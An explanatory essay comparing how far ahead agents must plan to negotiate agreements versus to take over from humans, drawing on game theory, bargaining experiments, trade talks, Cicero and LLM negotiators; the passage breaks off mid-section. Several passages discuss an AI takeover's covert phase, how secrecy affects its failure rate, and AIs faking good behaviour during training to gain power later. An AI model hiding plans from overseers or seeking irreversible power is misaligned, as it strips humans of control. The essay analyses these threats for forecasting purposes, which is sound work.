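# Planning horizons in negotiating agreements and in AI takeover scenarios

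## What is a planning horizon, and what is being compared?

A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent looks when it decides what to do. It is short for a shopper buying bread for tomorrow and long for a forester planting oaks. Planning horizons matter for two things that AI systems may come to do, both of which require planning around how others will respond. One is negotiating a settlement, an agreement that the parties accept because each prefers it to no deal. The other is takeover, in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains power that humans cannot take back.

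Negotiating a settlement seems to require only short plans, since the parties exchange a few offers and then sign or walk away. A takeover seems to require long plans, with months of preparation in which each stage depends on the one before. If both impressions are right, and AI systems learn to carry out short plans before long ones, they would become good negotiators some time before they became capable of takeover. People could use their negotiating ability during that interval without yet facing systems capable of takeover. Whether the interval exists depends a good deal on what "long" means.

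### Five meanings of "horizon"

Search depth is how many moves and replies ahead a planner looks before it acts. A driver who wonders whether changing lanes will make the car behind brake is looking one move and one reply ahead.

Steps in a plan are dependent when all of them must succeed for the plan to succeed. A traveller with a connecting flight must find their passport, reach the airport, clear security and make the connection, and a failure at any of these steps ruins the trip.

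Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the task, and calendar duration is the time that passes between its start and end. An accountant may need six hours to prepare a small firm's tax return, while eight months pass between the first receipt and the tax office's letter.

An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. A 25-year-old who joins a pension scheme cares about an outcome forty years away, even though filling in the form takes ten minutes.

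The five can differ greatly. Suppose a union and an employer spend a year bargaining over pay. They exchange offers about once a month, and board meetings and members' votes fill most of the time between. Before each offer, the union's negotiator asks how the employer will answer and what the union could answer in turn. No move during the year requires looking further ahead than those two replies. A game of blitz chess is nearly the reverse. The figures below are invented but realistic in size.

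| | Year-long pay negotiation | Blitz chess game |
|---|---|---|
| Search depth | Two replies | Eight or more moves in a sharp position |
| Dependent steps | Few, since the union can follow a refused offer with another | Up to forty moves, many of which can lose the game |
| Task length | About 100 hours of skilled work | Ten minutes |
| Calendar duration | One year | Ten minutes |
| Goal horizon | Decades of pay and pensions | The end of the game |

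The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks is the time horizon reported by the research organisation METR (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the consecutive working time a person would need. Readers often mistake this for how long a model can work alone, but the model usually works much faster than the person would. METR also cautions that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Bargaining and seizing power both consist largely of dealing with others, so a time horizon measured on solitary tasks is an uncertain guide to a model's ability at either.

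Researchers who build AI agents tend to count steps instead. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. This is close to counting dependent steps, except that a required step may allow several tries. The survey also distinguishes the horizon from two properties of AI systems that the literature often confuses with it: how much text a model can process at once, and whether a system retains information between sessions. An agent that can process only a little text at once may still finish a long task if the software around it keeps summarising the earlier work.

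### How shallow search can serve distant ends

Backward induction is the exact method for planning around someone else's choices. The planner works out the last move first and reasons back to the present. Suppose a seller can ask £70, £95 or £110 for a bicycle that is worth £60 to the seller and £100 to the buyer, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. The buyer moves last, and will accept £70 or £95 but refuse £110. The seller would therefore gain £10, £35 or nothing, and so asks £95. This answer depends on the seller predicting the buyer's response correctly. If this buyer would refuse £95 out of annoyance, £70 is the better price.

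Longer games have too many possible sequences of moves for this method. A chess position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 possible sequences for the next two moves and about 590 trillion for the next ten. Game-playing programs therefore look only a limited number of moves ahead. According to *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012), a program usually builds a small tree of moves and replies from the present position, estimates the value of each position at the tree's edge, and applies backward induction to those estimates to choose a move. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that human chess players of every standard relied on essentially this kind of lookahead.

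The estimate at the edge comes from a value function, which rates how good a position is so that the planner can stop searching early. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), which analyses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and other programs, notes that a perfect value function would make search unnecessary, because it would already contain the solution to the game. Real value functions are imperfect, but they can be good enough for strong play without explicit search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the score that Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine, gives each legal move. Their program plays the move with the highest predicted score and does no explicit search. It reached a rating of 2895 in online blitz games against humans, which is grandmaster level.

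Search still helped the programs that had it. In the same researchers' tournament, the value network of DeepMind's AlphaZero scored 1992 alone and 2470 with search added. The searchless program also depended on search indirectly, because it was trained on about 15 billion ratings from Stockfish, which took about 8,900 days of computing on a single processor. An agent can manage with shallow search when it, or its teacher, has seen many similar positions. AI systems can practise many negotiations and learn from the results. But no record of takeovers exists, so a system would have to build its value function from simulations or from related skills such as hacking and politics, and it is unclear how well those would carry over.

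Replanning is the other device. The agent acts on a short plan, observes the result and plans again. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to control engineering and operations research in the 1960s and 1970s and shows that modern game programs share its structure. At each turn the planner considers sequences of, say, ℓ actions and scores each one as

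r₁ + r₂ + … + r_ℓ + V(s_ℓ),

where the r terms are the rewards expected at each step and V(s_ℓ) is the value function's estimate of the position at the end. It takes the first action of the best sequence, throws the rest away, and begins afresh from wherever it has landed. The backgammon program TD-Gammon looks only one or two steps ahead in this manner, because the dice multiply the possibilities so quickly. In its 1996 version it made up for this by playing out many quick simulated games from each candidate position.

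Both parts of the formula matter. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts forever but plans only N steps ahead and ignores everything later. However often it replans, it never works towards a capability that pays off only after more than N steps. The same planner will build that capability if it is given a value function that assigns enough value to a half-built version.

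A long task does not necessarily require looking far ahead. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) mapped every state of 155 test environments, most of them drawn from video games and lasting 10 to 200 steps. Their "effective horizon" is roughly the number of steps an agent must look ahead to identify its next best action, if it judges the positions at the end of its search by playing on at random. In most of the environments, this was far shorter than the task. In about two-thirds, one step was enough, because the action that did best when followed by random moves was also the best action. However, these environments were deterministic, meaning that the same action from the same state always has the same result, and a bargaining partner or a security team is less predictable.

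Planning further ahead can even worsen performance when the planner's predictions are poor. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was worse than at the planner's usual 6, because prediction errors accumulated with each step. In chess, however, Bertsekas reports the prevailing belief that long lookahead is the main reason for the strength of the leading programs. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so predictions stay accurate however far ahead the program looks.

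### Being able to carry out a plan and wanting its result

An agent's goal horizon can be much longer than its search depth. Reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward) can express this difference with discount factors. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for every step of delay. It gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *POMRL* (2022) uses one discount factor for planning and a larger one for judging the results. An agent with little data about its surroundings can do better, even when judged by the larger factor, if it plans with the smaller one. The best planning horizon grows as the agent's data improve.

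What a system can do is also separate from what it cares about. An AI system might manage a year-long project competently but be indifferent to everything after the deadline, or it might care about the next century but do a week's work badly. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, asks whether training on long tasks would produce long-term goals. The basic argument against this is that training gives a system no direct incentive to care about anything after the training episode ends, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year. The author still has some intuition that fairly long episodes make such goals at least somewhat more likely.

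A deliberate takeover requires both the ability to seize power and the goal of doing so. A system that cares only about the next five minutes has no reason to begin a plan that takes a month. The comparison with settlement, however, is about ability, and a system's lack of interest in power is not evidence that it is unable to seize it.

### Which errors end the attempt

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given success so far. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord borrows the concept from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail. If the hazard rate is a constant h per step, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. At 1% per step, an agent completes ten steps about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. The constant rate was a first approximation,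 and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted new evidence that the rate falls as the task proceeds.

The hazard rate counts only terminal failures, which are mistakes that end the attempt. It excludes recoverable errors, which the agent can notice and correct without ending the attempt. If the agent in the example above caught and repaired half of its mistakes, its hazard rate would drop to 0.5% and it would complete the hundred steps about 61% of the time.

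Whether an error is recoverable depends partly on the agent and partly on the world. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model answer questions by following links through a network of facts. One version took the most promising link at each step, while another simulated where the links led before choosing. The first version often went wrong within a few decisions and rarely recovered. The second made its first error later and recovered much more often. The researchers then fixed the model's first move. The methods performed equally well after a correct move, but all of them failed after a "myopic trap", a link that looked best at the time but led somewhere bad, so looking ahead helped the model avoid the trap but not escape it.

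### Three claims about why takeover might be harder

The simplest claim is that takeover requires a longer plan than settlement, measured by dependent steps, task length, or search depth. A long calendar duration alone doesn't support this claim, since the pay negotiation lasts a year but requires looking only two replies ahead. A distant goal doesn't support it either, because an agent with a good value function can pursue one by replanning. The claim would fail if an AI could take over through a series of opportunities, each worth taking for its own sake.

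A related claim is that errors compound. To have an even chance of completing ten dependent steps, an agent can have a failure rate of at most about 6.7% per step. For a hundred steps, the limit is about 0.7%. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument applies only if takeover requires more dependent steps than negotiating an agreement, and it is much weaker where mistakes are recoverable.

The claim about secrecy does not depend on the plan's length. A takeover plan may have a covert phase, during which discovery would let others stop it. Any error that reveals the plan during that phase is a terminal failure, even if the plan has only five steps. Secrecy also makes replanning harder, because trying something out may attract attention. Negotiators have secrets too, especially the worst terms they would accept. But if a union's minimum leaks to the employer, the union can still settle, though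 probably for less money.

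## How far ahead must negotiators look?

In economists' model of the simplest kind of bargaining, two people can haggle forever, and each needs to look only one offer ahead. Experiments suggest that many people look about that far or less, even when the game rewards looking further. Their shortsightedness seems to affect how they divide the money more than whether they agree. Looking further ahead is more useful when a negotiator has to win over several parties in the right order, or when the agreement must last for decades.

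### Bargaining without a deadline

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two people who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. Suppose Ann and Ben have £100. Ann proposes a split, which Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he makes the next proposal, and they can keep alternating without limit. Their only pressure to agree is impatience. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the money by a discount factor d, so at d = 0.9 a promise of £100 next round is worth £90 now. Ann and Ben are equally patient, each cares only about their own money, and both know all of this.

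Let x be the share that a proposer can expect to keep. If Ben refuses Ann's offer, he becomes the proposer and keeps x one round later, which is worth dx to him now. He will accept anything at least as good as dx, so Ann offers exactly that and keeps the remaining 1 − dx. But Ann is a proposer too, so the share she keeps must also equal x:

x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d).

Ben receives a share of d/(1 + d). At d = 0.9, Ann keeps £52.63 and Ben accepts £47.37 at once. Her advantage comes from going first, and it shrinks as the two become more patient. At d = 0.99, she keeps only £50.25.

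This derivation assumes that every proposer expects the same share. To check that, let M be the largest share a proposer could get in any equilibrium and m the smallest. A proposer can never keep more than 1 − dm, because the other person can count on at least m in the next round. By the same reasoning, a proposer never has to settle for less than 1 − dM. M − m is therefore at most d(M − m), and since d is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

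Ann and Ben don't have to think about the tenth offer or the hundredth. If Ben refuses, he is in exactly the position Ann was in a moment earlier, so the single number x summarizes everything that could happen afterwards. It is like the value a chess program assigns to a position, except that x is exact and not an estimate. Ann and Ben still care about the more distant future, even though they compare only this offer with the next.

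A firm deadline makes the problem harder, because the rounds now differ and the bargainers must reason back from the last one. With only one round, Ann can demand almost everything, since Ben's alternative is nothing. With two rounds, Ben makes the final demand, and waiting for it is worth £90 to him, so Ann can keep only £10.

| Rounds allowed | What Ann keeps at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | £100 |
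| 2 | £10 |
| 3 | £91 |
| 10 | £34 |
| 11 | £69 |
| No limit | £53 |

In theory, Ann's share doubles if the limit is eleven rounds instead of ten, and she can work this out only by reasoning backward from the last round. Patience matters with or without a limit. If Ben were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8 while Ann's stayed at 0.9, she would keep about £71 in the game without a limit.

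Rubinstein's result depends on the assumption that the parties can only wait while they disagree. A union, however, can strike or keep working during talks with an employer. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* analyses disputes like this, in which the parties' actions determine what each of them receives until they agree. If the parties are patient enough, such a game can have several equilibria, including some with long delays, even though everyone is rational and fully informed. The union then needs to predict both the employer's next offer and its conduct during the dispute. In *Reinterpreting the meaning of breakdown*, Vidal-Puga (2005) studied another variant, in which the last offer becomes final if the talks break down. Rubinstein's division is still possible, but so are delayed agreements, some of which may be better for the proposer.

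John Nash's earlier paper, *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), identifies a deal without modelling the sequence of offers. This deal, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If the bicycle worth £60 to its seller and £100 to the buyer sells at a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p, and the product is largest at £80. If the buyer could get an equally good bicycle elsewhere for £90, she would be £10 better off even without this deal. Her gain from agreeing would then fall to 90 − p, and the solution would fall to £75.

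Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, describes Nash and Rubinstein as offering two different justifications for an even split. Nash's requires knowing what each side wants, including how much it dislikes risk, and what each side will have if the talks fail, but it doesn't require looking ahead through offers and replies. The no-deal outcome may still lie some way in the future. A union deciding whether to accept 3% has to estimate how long its members could afford to strike and how much business the employer would lose. It can forecast both sides' finances in this way without predicting any bargaining moves.

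### What people do when the game has an end

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), Johnson, Camerer and colleagues tested whether people reason back from the end of a negotiation. Their game had at most three rounds. One player made the offers in rounds one and three, the other in round two, and the sum to be divided changed each round.

A sum of $5 that halves after each refusal shows how the reasoning works. In round three, $1.25 is left. The first player can offer a cent and keep the rest, because a refusal would leave both with nothing. In round two, $2.50 is left, and the second player must offer the first player $1.25, who would otherwise wait for round three. The second player can expect to get the other $1.25 by refusing the opening offer, so the first player should open by offering $1.25 and keep $3.75.

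Participants facing other people offered $2.11 on average, much closer to an equal split of $2.50 than to the equilibrium offer. They offered $1.84 to computer players that they knew would follow the equilibrium strategy, and $1.22 after the researchers taught them backward induction.

The researchers also recorded what participants looked at before deciding, using a method Crawford (2015) describes in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*. The screen hid the amount available in each round, and participants could uncover the amounts one at a time, as often as they liked. They could not write the amounts down, and because these varied between games, remembering them from earlier games did not help. Someone using backward induction would look at the last amount first, then compare it with the second, and then the second with the first. Instructed participants did roughly this. Among the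 others, about 10% never looked at the last amount, and those whose searches least resembled backward induction also made decisions furthest from the equilibrium. Crawford reports evidence that some participants treated the opening offer as if it were the only one, some looked one round ahead, and some looked the full two rounds ahead.

Researchers disagree about how much of the departure from equilibrium reflects fairness. A proposer might know that the equilibrium offer is $1.25 and still offer more, out of generosity or because an insulted opponent might refuse. Neither motive applies when the opponent is a computer, so if fairness explained everything, offers to computers should have dropped to about $1.25. They stayed higher, and Johnson and colleagues therefore reject theories that explain the generous offers by social preferences alone. Replacing people with computers lowered the average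 offer by 27 cents, and instruction lowered it by another 62. On a simple reading, about 30% of the departure came from fairness or fear of refusal and 70% from limited computation. Crawford, interpreting the same study, attributes roughly half to each. The instruction may also have suggested to participants which answer the experimenters considered correct, in which case 62 cents would overstate the role of computation.

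Later experiments also suggest that people pay little attention to how many rounds a game has. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reviews this research. In one experiment it covers, from 2024, changing the number of rounds did not change how people bargained, although in theory it can change the shares enormously. In another, from 1996, changing what players would receive without a deal moved their demands in the direction that theory predicts, but not by the predicted amount. People in these experiments seem to respond more readily to their alternatives, as Nash's theory requires, than to the number of moves remaining.

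Fairness is less likely to explain short-sightedness on a game show. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022; final version March 2026) analysed more than 40 years of *The Price Is Right*. In one part of the show, three contestants take turns spinning a wheel once or twice, and the highest total that does not exceed a dollar wins. The first contestant needs a total that will beat both rivals, but many contestants appear to consider only their chance of beating the next one. Large prizes did not eliminate the mistake, though contestants' choices improved over the decades.

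### What short-sightedness costs

In the three-round game, looking only a short way ahead led the first player to offer $2.11 instead of $1.25, which gave the other player an extra 86 cents, or about a sixth of the $5 sum. This did not make agreement less likely, since a more generous offer is, if anything, easier to accept.

Short-sighted refusals are more wasteful. A second player who turns down $1.50 in the hope of more can expect only $1.25 from the next round if the opponent reasons correctly, and the refusal also halves the sum available to both players. They still have two more chances to agree, so one such mistake does not usually prevent a deal, although a run of them can.

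Looking further ahead than the other party can also backfire. A negotiator who works out that $1.25 is the equilibrium offer risks a refusal by offering it to someone who hasn't. Crawford notes that people in such games often turned down small or moderate offers that would have left them better off. Johnson and colleagues found that when trained participants bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. Negotiators therefore benefit from knowing how far ahead the other person looks. Someone who has met many similar people may predict their replies better than someone who can solve the game.

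### Campaigns made of many deals

These experiments have two players, one sum of money and a fixed order of moves. In a corporate merger or a military alliance, negotiators often have to decide whom to talk to and in what order. James Sebenius of Harvard Business School uses the term "negotiation campaign" for a set of separate deals that together produce a final agreement with enough support to last. Planning a campaign can require looking much further ahead than exchanging offers does.

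*How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, describes Sebenius's method of backward mapping. The negotiator lists everyone who is or could become involved, along with their interests and what each would have without a deal. The negotiator then estimates how hard each would be to win over, how valuable their support would be, and who influences whom. Starting with the party who is hardest to persuade, the negotiator asks which earlier agreements, and with whom, would make that party most likely to say yes. The negotiator repeats the question for each of those people until reaching someone they can approach today.

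The order in which a negotiator recruits parties can matter even when the chain of agreements is short. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States wanted a broad coalition against Iraq. A common rule of thumb is to sign up allies first, and Israel looked like the strongest US ally in the region. But Israel's formal membership might have kept Arab states out, so the US government left Israel out and began with other countries. American officials had to look only one reply ahead to see the danger, but they had to consider the replies of governments that had not yet joined the negotiations.

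Paramount's pursuit of the film and television company Warner Bros. shows a longer chain. In December 2025 Warner Bros. agreed to a buyout by Netflix worth nearly $83 billion. Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, wanted the company too. According to the Program on Negotiation's *In the Negotiation Campaign for Warner Bros., Did Paramount Lose the Plot?*, he worked on the people who could influence the outcome as well as on the Warner Bros. board:

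1. He and his lawyers argued publicly that a Netflix takeover would harm competition. Netflix and Warner Bros. regarded some of their statements as misleading, but politicians and the media repeated them.
2. He made his case to President Trump, US senators, Democratic state attorneys general and President Macron of France. Paramount also pressed the US Justice Department to speed up its review of Paramount's own offer.
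3. Shareholders in Warner Bros. grew worried about a long regulatory fight over the Netflix deal and persuaded the board to reopen talks with Paramount.
4. The Ellison family and their financing partner committed $47 billion, Paramount took on more than $70 billion in debt, and the offer reached $110 billion.
5. Netflix withdrew in February 2026 and collected a $2.8 billion break-up fee, which Paramount paid.

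Reasoning backwards from the board leads to the shareholders, then to their fear of regulators, and then to the politicians and journalists who could increase that fear. This plan is about four links deep, considerably deeper than anything in the laboratory. However, the article infers the plan from what happened, and improvised responses that succeed can look planned afterwards.

Even if Ellison did plan it all, most of the individual conversations were replaceable, since he could try another senator if one was unmoved. Suppose a campaign must win over five parties, with an 80% chance of success with each. It succeeds only about 33% of the time. If the negotiator can make a second, independent attempt with each party, or find a substitute equally likely to agree, the chance of success at each stage rises to 96% and the chance of overall success to about 82%. A campaign can therefore have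 many stages without being fragile, though second attempts are rarely independent of the first.

Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that the company had modelled various bidding scenarios in advance and decided how to respond to each, with a limit of $27.75 a share. When the new Paramount offer arrived, Netflix immediately decided to leave the bidding. A bidder with a firm limit does not have to predict how a bidding war will unfold, because it will not pay more than that limit whatever the rival does next.

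### Agreements that have to last

Winning the bid may turn out badly for Paramount, because media mergers have often failed and the combined company will carry heavy debt. Many agreements similarly take months to negotiate and have consequences that last for years.

To cooperate, countries have to agree on terms and then keep to them. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argued that countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms.

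An invented fisheries dispute shows both effects. Two countries each earn $1 million a year from a depleted sea. If both respect quotas, each earns $3 million. A country that secretly overfishes earns $5 million for one year, after which the agreement collapses and both return to $1 million for good. With a yearly discount factor d, respecting the quotas pays if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),

which is true whenever d is at least 0.5. Countries that care enough about later years can therefore keep the agreement without anyone to enforce it.

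Suppose the two countries have not yet settled the quotas. One proposal would give the northern country $4 million a year and the southern country $2 million, and the other would reverse the figures. Either is better for both countries than the present $1 million. If the southern country holds out for another year, it loses $1 million compared with conceding now. If holding out makes the northern country concede, the southern country gains an extra $2 million in every later year. Holding out for the year is worthwhile if the chance that the other side will concede is greater than (1 − d)/2d, which is 50% at d = 0.5, about 6% at d = 0.9 and about 0.5% at d = 0.99. Two patient countries may therefore each find it worth waiting for the other to concede, while fish stocks continue to decline.

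The long future in Fearon's argument is a goal horizon. Each country needs to care about later years and have some idea of what the quotas will be worth, but its choice each year is only between conceding and waiting. The quotas' worth is hard to estimate because a quota that looks generous today may be ruinous if the fish move north. Perhaps no negotiator can predict whether they will, however many moves ahead the negotiator can look.

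Negotiators can avoid some of the need for such predictions by writing clauses that let them reconsider. The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020 runs for 16 years unless the United States, Mexico and Canada extend it, with a joint review after six years. Any of the three may leave on six months' notice. Clauses like these are a form of replanning. They also reduce what a country gains by holding out, because a bad bargain need not last forever. But they give each party less assurance that the others will stay, so businesses may hesitate to build factories that depend on the agreement. Review clauses are also useful only if the parties can still undo what they agreed, and a country that has destroyed its weapons or given up territory cannot recover its old position just by leaving the agreement.

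In 2025 the US government deferred much more to later talks. President Trump announced high tariffs in April, then paused them for ninety days and urged other countries to negotiate in the meantime. One of his advisers spoke of 90 possible deals in 90 days. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Deals Need More Than Ninety Days* (2025), only two had been reached by 7 July: a signed agreement with the United Kingdom and a preliminary one with Vietnam. The five-page British agreement was mostly a framework for further talks.

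More deals followed, but several did not hold. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, lists some of them in *Trump's Vaunted 'Trade Deals' Are Much Less than Meet the Eye*. Malaysia's trade minister declared his country's October 2025 agreement void after the US Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs in February 2026. Indonesia says its agreement never entered into force, and Bangladesh's new government is reviewing a deal its predecessor signed three days before an election. A short plan was enough to get the deals signed, but it was a poor basis for agreements whose main attraction was relief from a threat, since the court's ruling presumably made having no deal much less costly.

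### Why trade talks take years

Ordinary trade negotiations take far longer than ninety days. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) studied 20 bilateral US trade agreements. Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025) charts the institute's data. On average, the agreements were signed 18 months after talks began and implemented 45 months after talks began. Fourteen were signed within 18 months. The quickest took four months to sign and the slowest took 38.

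Much of that time has little to do with bargaining. On average, 27 of the 45 months came after the countries had signed. Hutt's *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take* contrasts Jordan's agreement, which took effect a year and a half after talks began, with Panama's, which took eight and a half years because of concerns about labour practices and tax transparency. PIIE also estimated that negotiations took roughly half as long when the partner was a monarch, and that agreements signed in a US presidential election year took about 40% less time than others. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 20 cases, but domestic politics is a more likely explanation for such differences than the number of moves negotiators had to consider.

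The Council on Foreign Relations gives a longer average of 917 days, or about 30 months, for concluding trade talks. It does not specify which talks it counted, so reconciling its figure with PIIE's 18 months involves some guesswork. The most useful comparison is *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021), which covers 68 attempts by the United States and Canada to negotiate trade agreements between 1980 and 2020, including some with many partners and some that failed. The median was 18 months, but a few very long negotiations raised the mean to 28.6. Successful and ongoing talks had lasted 21.8 months on average, and failed ones 36.6. PIIE's average is probably lower because its sample contained only signed agreements with one partner. An average that included larger groups of countries, or failures, could easily be near 30 months.

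A long negotiation may contain few moves. Konken found that Canada's trade talks lasted 36.5 months on average and had seven formal rounds, or about one every five months. Its talks with South Korea took 103 months and had 11 rounds. A Canadian negotiator who thinks two rounds ahead may therefore be planning for most of the coming year. A round also involves much more work than a single offer in an experiment, because it covers many issues and officials consult industries and other ministries between rounds. Konken notes that governments often reuse text from earlier treaties, which saves them from working out the consequences of every clause again.

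About 46% of the negotiations in Konken's data produced no agreement. She counted talks as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet within the next 12. Her data cover only negotiations that governments announced, so they leave out any that began and ended in secret.

Some of the failures were hard to foresee. Canada's talks with Thailand ended in 2015 because of a military coup. Others followed a change of leader, as when Justin Trudeau's government halted negotiations with Japan after seven rounds and with India after ten. Konken also found that failure became more likely as countries signed more agreements, and she suggests that countries with many deals had less to lose by going without another. This fits Nash's emphasis on what each side has if talks fail. Better lookahead could not have reconciled the two sides, but it might have helped governments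 avoid talks where their positions were incompatible.

A failed negotiation usually leaves the parties able to try something else. Canada spent 113 months and 12 rounds seeking a joint agreement with Honduras, Guatemala, Nicaragua and El Salvador, then gave up and pursued one with Honduras alone. Its talks with the European Free Trade Association stopped for six years, largely over access to Canada's shipbuilding market, but still ended in an agreement in 2007. In every other case in Konken's data where countries tried again, they began a new draft instead of reviving the old one, so they lost their earlier work.

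## How far ahead do AI negotiators plan?

AI systems have negotiated well while looking only one turn ahead or finding acceptable terms largely by trial and error. Two language models bargaining with each other nearly always reach a deal. Agreement is less reliable in some settings with several parties, and planning is harder when early commitments restrict later ones. These harder settings differ from simpler ones in several ways besides length.

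### Cicero, one turn at a time

In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, the first AI system to play the board game Diplomacy at a human level. In the game, seven players command European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for regions called supply centres. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, after which everyone submits orders simultaneously. Allies are valuable because one player's units can support another's attack, but the rules do not bind players to their promises.

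Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system that treated every turn as a small game of its own. It worked roughly as follows:

1. A model trained on human games predicted each player's orders from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. A planning algorithm adjusted the predictions for self-interest, so that orders which would benefit a player became more likely even if the player had promised something else.
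3. A value function rated the positions that the orders would lead to.
4. Cicero chose the orders that did best against its predictions.
5. For each message, the planner gave a language model an "intent": the orders Cicero meant to give, and the orders it wanted from the recipient. It considered only orders that the recipient might plausibly give. The language model then wrote a message to match.
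6. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would have weakened Cicero's position, for instance by warning a player of an attack.

Cicero updated its intents every time it sent or received a message.

In the second step, the planner gives each possible set of orders *a* a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human would give those orders after this conversation, Q(a) is their value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human play. In an invented example, England has promised to retreat, and the model of human play gives an 80% chance of a retreat and 20% of an attack. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England and λ is 0.05, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of about 7.4, which raises its probability to 65%. Cicero can therefore prepare for a betrayal without classifying the promise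 as a lie. Each player's best orders depend on everyone else's, so the algorithm repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of a game in which Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. In the first, England agreed. Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and it pulled back its own fleet and began moving its armies away from the coast. In the second, England replied with hostility. Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90%, so it attacked with its fleet and kept its armies on the coast to defend. In the third, England agreed on condition that France vacate two regions. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place, because moving them would have left France exposed.

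Cicero learned its value function by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. An earlier program without that penalty had been superhuman in two-player Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans, because it did not play the way potential allies expected.

Cicero played anonymously in 40 games of an online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Each game had seven players, so equally skilled players would average 14.3%.

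Cicero's planner searched only one turn ahead and relied on the value function to evaluate the rest of the game. That function rated board positions without taking the conversations into account, so a reputation for honesty did not affect its ratings. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the rest of the game.

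In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined how much Cicero's success depended on its conversation. They ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20. Its copies held about 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they had played only as well as the humans.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded the orders each player planned before the talks began. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient switched to the suggested move. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts on other humans, and Cicero in 10.9%. The players knew that an AI was taking part and became good at identifying it, which may have made it less persuasive.

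Cicero also seems to have broken fewer promises than humans did, though the automatic method for detecting broken promises was right only about half the time. But human players judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. In separate games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, too small a gain to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of a middling power added 2.8.

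Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Cicero's communication as transactional, in contrast to the alliance-building of the best human players. An alliance may take several turns to pay off, so a planner that judges messages by their effect on the current turn would undervalue it. This would explain Cicero's weakness in building alliances, but nobody has tested whether Cicero would be more persuasive if it planned further ahead.

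### Language models bargaining in pairs

More recent AI negotiators are usually general-purpose language models with no separate planner. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between such models, using nine from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In these negotiations, a seller can make an item for $30, and a shop can sell it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and get nothing if they fail. The shop knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. As in Rubinstein's bargaining model, a deal loses value with delay. Each extra round multiplies its value by a discount factor, set between 0.4 and 0.9.

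Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs from the other's behaviour. If the shop opens, its offer reveals the demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, it proposes terms that only a high-demand shop would accept. A low-demand shop refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Negotiations in this equilibrium last 1.25 rounds on average. The seller only has to look one reply ahead, but it must also work out what that reply would reveal.

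In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average.

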